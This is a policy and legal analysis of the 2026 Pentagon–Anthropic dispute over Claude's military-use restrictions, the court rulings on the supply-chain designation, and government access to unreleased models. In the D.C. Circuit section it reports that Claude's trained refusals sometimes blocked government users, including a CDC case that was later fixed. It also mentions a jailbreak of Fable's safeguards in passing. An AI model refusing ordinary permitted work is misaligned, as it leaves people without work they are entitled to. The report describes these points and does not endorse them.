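In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government appears never to have issued an order under the Act. Instead it tried to exclude the company from government work as a security risk. A federal court in California ruled in August that this was illegal. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower ban under a different law, and that ban remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing.

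### "Any lawful use"

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, such as allowing offensive cyber operations. But the military's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might pick a target and launch a strike on its own.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, enforce these prohibitions by technical means, or switch off a model already running on military systems. The Pentagon already had Claude and mostly wanted Anthropic's permission to use it in the prohibited ways.

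In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism."

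Amodei defended the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei worried that Congress had written the existing surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible, so a lawful use could still be harmful. He also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

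The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits and a supplier shouldn't add its own. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the restrictions would have had little effect on the military, and the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits. Still, people can disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and a commander wouldn't want to settle the question with a contractor during an operation.

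Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Officials also believed Anthropic had raised concerns with its partner Palantir about the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied this and told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

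### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act.

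Accounts differ on what an order under the Act would have required. Anthropic's head of policy recalled a threat to make the company provide its services without the restrictions, and the government didn't dispute that description of the meeting. A senior defense official told Axios (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*) that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. That could have meant retraining Claude, which would be much harder to justify under the Act than changing contract terms.

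The Pentagon had a practical reason to want a deal. Claude was the only AI model on its classified systems at the time, and another official told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now."

Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do." He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. Michael called him a liar with a "God-complex," according to DW's *Pentagon pressures Anthropic in escalating AI showdown* (2026).

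At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

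### Did the government ever use the Act?

There is no sign that the Pentagon carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. In its California lawsuit, Anthropic challenged the president's order, Hegseth's order and the formal designation, none of which relied on the Act. Anthropic is very unlikely to have left out an order under the Act while it was fighting everything else. A secret order is conceivable, but it would have made little sense while the government was publicly removing Claude from its systems.

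The Pentagon came closest to compelling Anthropic when Hegseth declared that the company would keep serving it during a six-month transition to a replacement. He cited no law requiring this. Anthropic had already offered to help, so nobody had to establish whether such a law existed.

### The two supply chain laws

A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from certain purchases. Two laws authorize these designations. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that foreign enemies could hide malicious code or defective parts in military technology. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers more kinds of conduct and more agencies. Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic on March 3.

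| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, plus extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What the government may do | Exclude the supplier from the military's national security systems | Bar an agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
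| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result for Anthropic | Overturned on August 27 | Upheld on September 25; rehearing request pending |

Under either law, the secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity went much further, since it covered business unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized it.

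Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. He argued that the company was seeking an "operational veto," that it could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

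### Can a supplier be both essential and a risk?

In a single meeting, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought this undermined the government's claim that it feared sabotage. She thought Michael's email and the government's talks with Anthropic that spring about using Mythos undermined it too.

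Claude could have been both essential and risky, because the more an army relies on one supplier, the more it suffers if that supplier lets it down. But the remedies for the two problems conflict. An order under the Defense Production Act would have kept Claude in the systems that the designation removed it from, and an official who really feared that Anthropic would poison its models wouldn't force the company to supply them. The threats make more sense as two ways of pressuring Anthropic to sign.

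### The California case

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California it argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the 2010 law. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

On free speech, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years and given the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" when they announced its punishment.

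The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the government's lawyers were now saying that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that was the fear, she reasoned, signing on February 27 wouldn't have protected Anthropic. Developers have less reason to give in if the government may punish them anyway.

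Lin also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before excluding it. The company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's belief that it could interfere with Claude during an operation. Michael warned in a court declaration on March 17 that Anthropic might shut Claude off, but he dropped that claim a week later.

Lin concluded that the 2010 law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms isn't a saboteur. Hegseth had also ignored required procedures. He gave no sign of having considered milder measures. The rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

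Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The ruling protects a company from some kinds of punishment for refusing, but not from losing the government's business.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, thought even this went too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is probably the Pentagon's best argument, and it was received much better in Washington.

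### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case proceeded. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

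On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had sometimes stopped government users from doing what they wanted. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

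The decision depended largely on the word "manipulate." The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" but finding them irrelevant. Anthropic's lack of a remote kill switch didn't help its case, because the company trains each new version of Claude and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

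The evidence of past refusals was weaker than the majority suggested. In the incident that Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. It refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the majority was judging a future risk, and courts usually defer to the military on such risks.

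The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, a refusal the First Amendment doesn't protect, and not for campaigning for AI regulation. Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism was decisive. They differed partly because she was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contained the most hostile language. On the law, the rulings are compatible, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition in the 2010 law.

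Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, because it follows words such as "sabotage" in the statute. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat itself.

Her warning applies to safety promises. If honest motives don't matter, the safeguards a developer trains into a model can make the developer a supply chain risk. It is harder to call a developer a supply chain risk for withholding a model, because declining to sell one model doesn't manipulate the others. But officials could argue that a company willing to withhold a model for safety reasons might one day restrict the models the government already uses. A developer with large government sales would have to take the threat of that label seriously.

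The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

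The court had not announced a decision on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict over motive also improve Anthropic's chances.

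There is no public sign of a settlement. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November. The two sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling before continuing the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so nearly all of the expected loss would come from other customers.

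These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had a strong incentive to make them large, but some of the damage was real. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the measures. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin replied that this was weak evidence of what the measures would have done, since she had blocked them in March. Both points seem right. Anthropic was in good financial shape after the dispute, but it might not have been if the court had taken six months to act. The surviving ban is also much narrower than the one the company assumed in its estimates, because it doesn't stop other agencies from using Claude or contractors from using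 it for unrelated work.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI did

The Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals. Elon Musk's xAI had already signed a contract to bring Grok onto classified systems when Hegseth met Amodei, though Axios reported that Grok might not be able to replace Claude fully. Google was still negotiating with the Pentagon, which wanted it to accept the "all lawful purposes" terms that Anthropic had rejected.

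OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer." Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, dismissed this layer as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. But their employers' willingness to make deals with the Pentagon meant that Anthropic's refusal hurt the government less, and it probably made it easier for Hegseth to drop the idea of compelling Anthropic.

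### What kind of promise was under pressure

The Pentagon demanded a released model without its usage restrictions. It may also have wanted the model's safeguards removed, if the official who spoke to Axios described the plan correctly. It did not ask Anthropic to hand over a withheld model or resume a halted training run. The restrictions came from Anthropic's usage policy, and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was not part of the dispute.

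The restriction on autonomous weapons comes fairly close to a promise to withhold a model. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for this purpose, much as a developer might argue that a model isn't yet safe enough to release. Anthropic held to that judgment even though it expected to lose a lot of money. This is some evidence that it would also defend a promise not to deploy a model, at least when the government applies pressure only through threats and lost business.

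A demand for a withheld model could go quite differently. The developer would be in a stronger position because the model would still be on its own servers. But the government could switch suppliers in February only because rivals offered something reasonably similar. If a developer had withheld a model because it was far more capable than any other, officials would have no good substitute and might not give up on an order under the Act so easily.

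Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to hold back regardless of what competitors did, took effect on the day of Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told DW that the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon negotiations. A company would probably say this even if the two were linked, but the only evidence of a link is the date. The new policy also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for, and two days later Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand.

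## What access does the US government now have to models that are not yet released?

No law gives the US government a general right to test or use an AI model before its release. Developers voluntarily let officials test unreleased models, and an executive order of June 2026 asks them to give the government up to 30 days of access to the models best at hacking. The detailed rules are secret. Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary, because the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline ten days after the president signed the order. In the known cases, officials have mostly wanted government access and a narrower release for everyone else.

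### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Some developers were already sharing unreleased models with the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers to look for national security risks, mainly hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gives security and intelligence agencies a larger role. Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the two, the requested period of access, which was 90 days in the draft and 30 in the order.

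The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, then decides which models are "covered frontier models." The order sets no threshold, so a developer can't tell from it whether a model is covered, but can ask the government while the model is still under development.

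If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer may also help officials choose those partners. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which could be long before the public does. The order doesn't specify whether the government's access ends then.

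The order is poorly suited to a model that a developer has decided to withhold. Officials would count the 30 days back from a planned release, and a developer that is withholding a model may have no release planned. The order also covers models based only on their hacking ability, so a model withheld because it could help make a biological weapon would be covered only if it was also very good at hacking.

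Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The disclaimer stops officials from citing Section 3 as authority for a license, but it doesn't stop them from using another law to block a release. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue the government for ignoring the disclaimer.

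Some critics thought the order was too weak. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order's text does allow this. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order also creates the government test that a mandatory system would need to determine when a model has become dangerous.

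### The rules are still secret

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, but the White House has not published the result. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for its release on September 1. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents.

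Large companies have read the unpublished framework, while the government largely left out developers of open-source models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) in The Next Web. In September, a coalition from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Two Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the industry's influence on it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

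It is still unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, raises these questions in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare (Conner, 2026). The last question matters to Anthropic, which had Britain's AI Security Institute test a model before its release.

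Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and might help criminals. It is less clear why the government needs to hide the terms on which it holds a company's model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an agency must stop using a model when the review ends, or what the agency may do with anything the model finds.

### The model Anthropic kept from general release

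Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April 2026 is the closest real case to a developer keeping a commitment not to deploy a model while the government wanted it. According to Ball and Frazier, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take a person about 20 hours. The companies that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software.

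The federal government also negotiated access, but Ball and Frazier don't name the agencies that received the model or give the terms. Little public information is available about either.

It's also unclear how hard officials pushed. By early May, the administration was considering a review system in which developers would give the government "first access" to models like Mythos. This suggests that officials wanted access to the model themselves, and Ball and Frazier don't report any pressure to release it to the public.

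Mythos is a weak test of whether a developer would resist government pressure, because Anthropic was willing to share the model with selected users. The government could become one of them without asking the company to reconsider a general release. The two would conflict if Anthropic thought that no outsider could safely have the model, or if an agency wanted to use it in a way that Anthropic considered dangerous.

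### How the government stopped a release

On June 9, Anthropic released two models that were essentially the same underneath. Fable 5 was for the public and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 was mostly for vetted organizations. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

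Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The company thought the technique was minor and had found that other public models could do the same things without it.

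| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Available to the public | Available mostly to vetted organizations |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Cleared for more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies |
| June 30 | Export controls lifted; back worldwide the next day | Export controls lifted |

Anthropic worked with the U.S. government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. So cooperating with testers before a release doesn't guarantee that the government will let the release stand. Officials may have had good reasons that they couldn't share, but nobody outside the government can check them.

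The partial clearance on June 26 let the government decide who could use Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards now allowed "certain trusted partners" to have it. The department didn't explain how it chose them, according to GovCon Wire. The news site Semafor put the number of institutions at more than 100, as reported in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. For four days, some government agencies could use a model that the government was keeping from most other people.

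To get its models back, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them, and to develop standards and protocols for releasing future models, according to DW. The episode shows that blocking a company's products is an effective way to get concessions from it, though these concessions seem sensible and Anthropic might have agreed to them anyway.

### Is this licensing?

OpenAI was preparing to release its GPT-5.6 models while Anthropic's were offline. On June 26, it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news." According to Stratfor, a political risk firm, OpenAI also said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved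 a broad launch.

Conner had these events in mind when he wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress in August. He argues that the system works like licensing because officials decide which tests a model must pass, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. He concedes that no single step creates a license. He adds that as long as the rules are secret, officials could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, though he doesn't suggest that this has happened.

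The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) shares Conner's view. In June, it called the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime," although the order's text says it does not create one.

The description is fair for June and July 2026, except that OpenAI was apparently free to release GPT-5.6 and chose not to risk it, whereas a company that needs a license breaks the law if it goes ahead without one. The difference matters if an official later asks for something the company strongly objects to giving, because the company can still legally refuse. The framework took effect out of public view in August, so it's hard to know how the system has worked since then.

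A licensing system, like a developer's promise to withhold a model, can keep dangerous models off the market, but officials could also use it to pressure a developer into handing over a withheld model. A developer that needs the government's goodwill to launch its next product will find it harder to refuse when an agency asks for a model it is holding back. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised this possibility in general terms when it asked whether officials would use the review period to extract concessions. There is no public evidence that officials have used this leverage to demand a withheld model.

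### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is not legally binding.

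As reported, the accord gives the government no new access to models, and the companies are mainly promising to police themselves. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies must hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

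An outside auditor could somewhat help a developer that wanted to resist. If the auditor had already written that a model wasn't ready, it would be harder for officials to argue that the developer was being too cautious, and for the developer's managers to change their minds quietly. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and neither the companies nor the administration has said whether an auditor could see a model that an agency was using in secret.

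### When does testing become use?

A developer that has promised not to deploy a dangerous model probably wouldn't break its promise by letting an agency test it. Safety frameworks rely on outside testing, and if every test counted as deployment, a developer could never get an independent opinion on a model it was withholding. But the frameworks don't clearly distinguish testing from deployment.

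An agency can run a model to learn about the model or to do the agency's own work. This distinction works reasonably well for most abilities, but badly for hacking. Suppose the NSA tests a withheld model by asking it to break into a copy of a popular internet router, and the model finds a flaw that nobody knew about. This is a good test, but the same flaw exists in routers abroad, and the NSA could use it for spying long after the test ended. The developer would have kept its promise to withhold the model, but the agency would still have gotten much of what it might want from it.

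The executive order allows for protections against this. It says the government's access should come with appropriate requirements on use, confidentiality and insider risks, and it creates a clearinghouse to get software flaws fixed. The secret framework may well require the NSA to report any flaws it finds, but it may also let the agency keep some for itself.

An agency could also move openly from testing models to using them. Another part of the order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, to help agencies get covered models for defense where appropriate. Three days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum that goes further, directing officials to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced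 Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon had already reached agreements in May to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

The order does not require developers to hand over a model and, as far as is known, neither does the memorandum. A developer could agree to a 30-day test and refuse anything more, but it would be harder to refuse officials a model they had already tried and liked. The test, like any limited release, might also strengthen the government's case under the Defense Production Act.

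If an agency tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer can set limits, watch for misuse and end the test on time. If the agency has a copy on a classified network, the developer may not be able to tell a test from an operation. Anthropic was in this position with Claude at the Pentagon. The order does not specify how agencies get access, so a developer that cares about its promise should probably insist on using its own servers.

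### Could the government order a company to wait or stop?

Trump claimed in September that the Defense Production Act and other existing laws are enough to rein in AI, Phillips reported. The events of June partly support that claim, because the government used export controls to get two models taken offline within hours. But it is much less clear that any existing law would support a general vetting system or an order to stop training.

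The government has not published the June order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world, for a previously uncontrolled product, was unprecedented.

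A company fighting such an order could reasonably argue that finding flaws in software is very different from building a weapon of mass destruction, though officials might reply that the same model could help with both. It could also argue that the law concerns foreigners' access, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans. No court considered these arguments before the government lifted the controls, because Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate.

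Mandatory vetting of all new models has a weaker legal basis. Ball and Frazier considered three laws in May. They thought courts would probably reject the stretched readings needed to use the president's emergency economic powers or the Communications Act of 1934, and they doubted that the Defense Production Act would fit. They didn't discuss export controls. The administration may not need a vetting law if developers agree to reviews because they fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

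Ordering a company to halt training would be harder still, and using the Defense Production Act to do it would be unprecedented. In practice, export controls might come closer to halting training. The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order on a model still in training would force its developer to take foreign researchers off the project. That could slow the work badly if the developer has many foreign researchers, but its American staff could continue.

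A developer can obey a government order to stop or wait without breaking a promise to pause or withhold a model. It is more likely to break the promise when the government lifts the order. By then it has lost weeks of sales, its customers are impatient, and it has written permission from the government to go ahead. The company could easily treat that permission as proof that the model is safe, but officials may have looked at little besides hacking, while the company's promise may also cover biological weapons and models that automate AI research.

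## How credible are these promises under state pressure?

Most commentators doubt that AI developers will keep a promise to pause or withhold a model once keeping it would hurt them, but nearly all base this view on competition between companies. The few who write about governments mostly expect them to get their way gradually, without a dramatic order. The main counterevidence is Anthropic's refusal in February 2026. It is decent evidence that a developer may resist a threat, but poor evidence of how one would respond to a binding order, especially one the public never hears about.

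### Verdicts on a promise that gave way to competition

The most detailed assessments are of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to hold back regardless of what rivals did. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favorably. In its view, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and rely on an exception in the old policy, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. GovAI prefers the third choice because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't follow in practice.

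GovAI still thought something had been lost, because a real pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act. Publishing a report that admits unacceptable risk and then deploying the model anyway won't get the same reaction. GovAI worried about this less than other critics did, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That reflects badly on the promise, since even a fairly friendly reviewer didn't believe it while it was in force.

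The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He agreed that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly and in advance, but thought it had broken promises that people had relied on and should face consequences even if the change was wise. From now on, he wrote, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He also expected a careless competitor to become an excuse for going ahead with almost anything.

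Zvi promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Nolan and Ortutay reported that Anthropic paused twice later in 2026, but this only partly addresses his doubt. The pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic apparently made them voluntarily, without its policy requiring them.

Zvi quotes a more sweeping claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone. As far as Yudkowsky could recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later always back out when the time comes. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had promised an ethics board. By Yudkowsky's account, Google then broke its side of the deal. If that is right, Hassabis kept his side, but it didn't help much because Google, the more powerful party, did not. A developer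 that relies on a government's assurances about how it will use a model could end up in the same position.

### Was the earlier promise ever unconditional?

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions to its restrictions, according to GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen them in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe very soon unless stopped. The exception applied only if AI was useful for stopping it. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make the case to the U.S. government for regulation.

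Many people had understood the policy as a stronger commitment. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

Zvi reproduces an old online exchange that became part of the argument. Someone had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the passage committing the company to pausing. After the February change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was, and that he and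 many colleagues had made the promises sound far more ironclad than they were.

I think Habryka has the better of this argument, even though the text is against him.

Anthropic let people believe that its promise had an exception for emergencies, when it actually applied only if competitors cooperated, which is a much weaker commitment.

Under state pressure, the wording of the exception matters more than the dispute about honesty. A defense official could argue that a hostile state is racing toward a dangerous model and that America needs a better one to defend itself, which is close to the original "extreme emergency." The official would have had to show that catastrophe was imminent, which is a high bar, but even the strictest version of the promise had an exception that a government could try to use.

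### Writers who address governments directly

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives the most detailed account of how a state might take control. It expects the government to escalate gradually, first demanding reports and tests that show what developers are doing, then attaching conditions to training and release. Next, the government would draw the companies into classified projects and give them priority access to chips and power. The government would seize a company only if these steps failed or a crisis struck, partly because a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution.

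If this is right, a promise to withhold a model may never face a single decisive test. By the time an agency asks for the model, the developer may already depend on the government for electricity and have security-cleared staff working on government projects. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA). It predicts that once a model becomes indispensable, the state will harden its position and the military will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the developer.

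The essay also argues that when Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, it accepted the main premise of the case for state control, that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products. A developer that keeps its promise to withhold a model may therefore attract state pressure that later forces it to break that promise. This is only a forecast, but the export controls of June 2026 fit it fairly well.

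On this account, China has even less need to seize its AI companies because it can steer them through licensing, access to computing power, state contracts and direct instructions. A Chinese developer's promise to withhold a model from its own government would presumably have very little credibility.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a promise to develop AI in humanity's interest, but that market incentives turned both into corporations guarding their investors' money. The public ownership they propose might remove the pressure to please investors. But it wouldn't protect a promise to withhold a model from the government, which would own the model.

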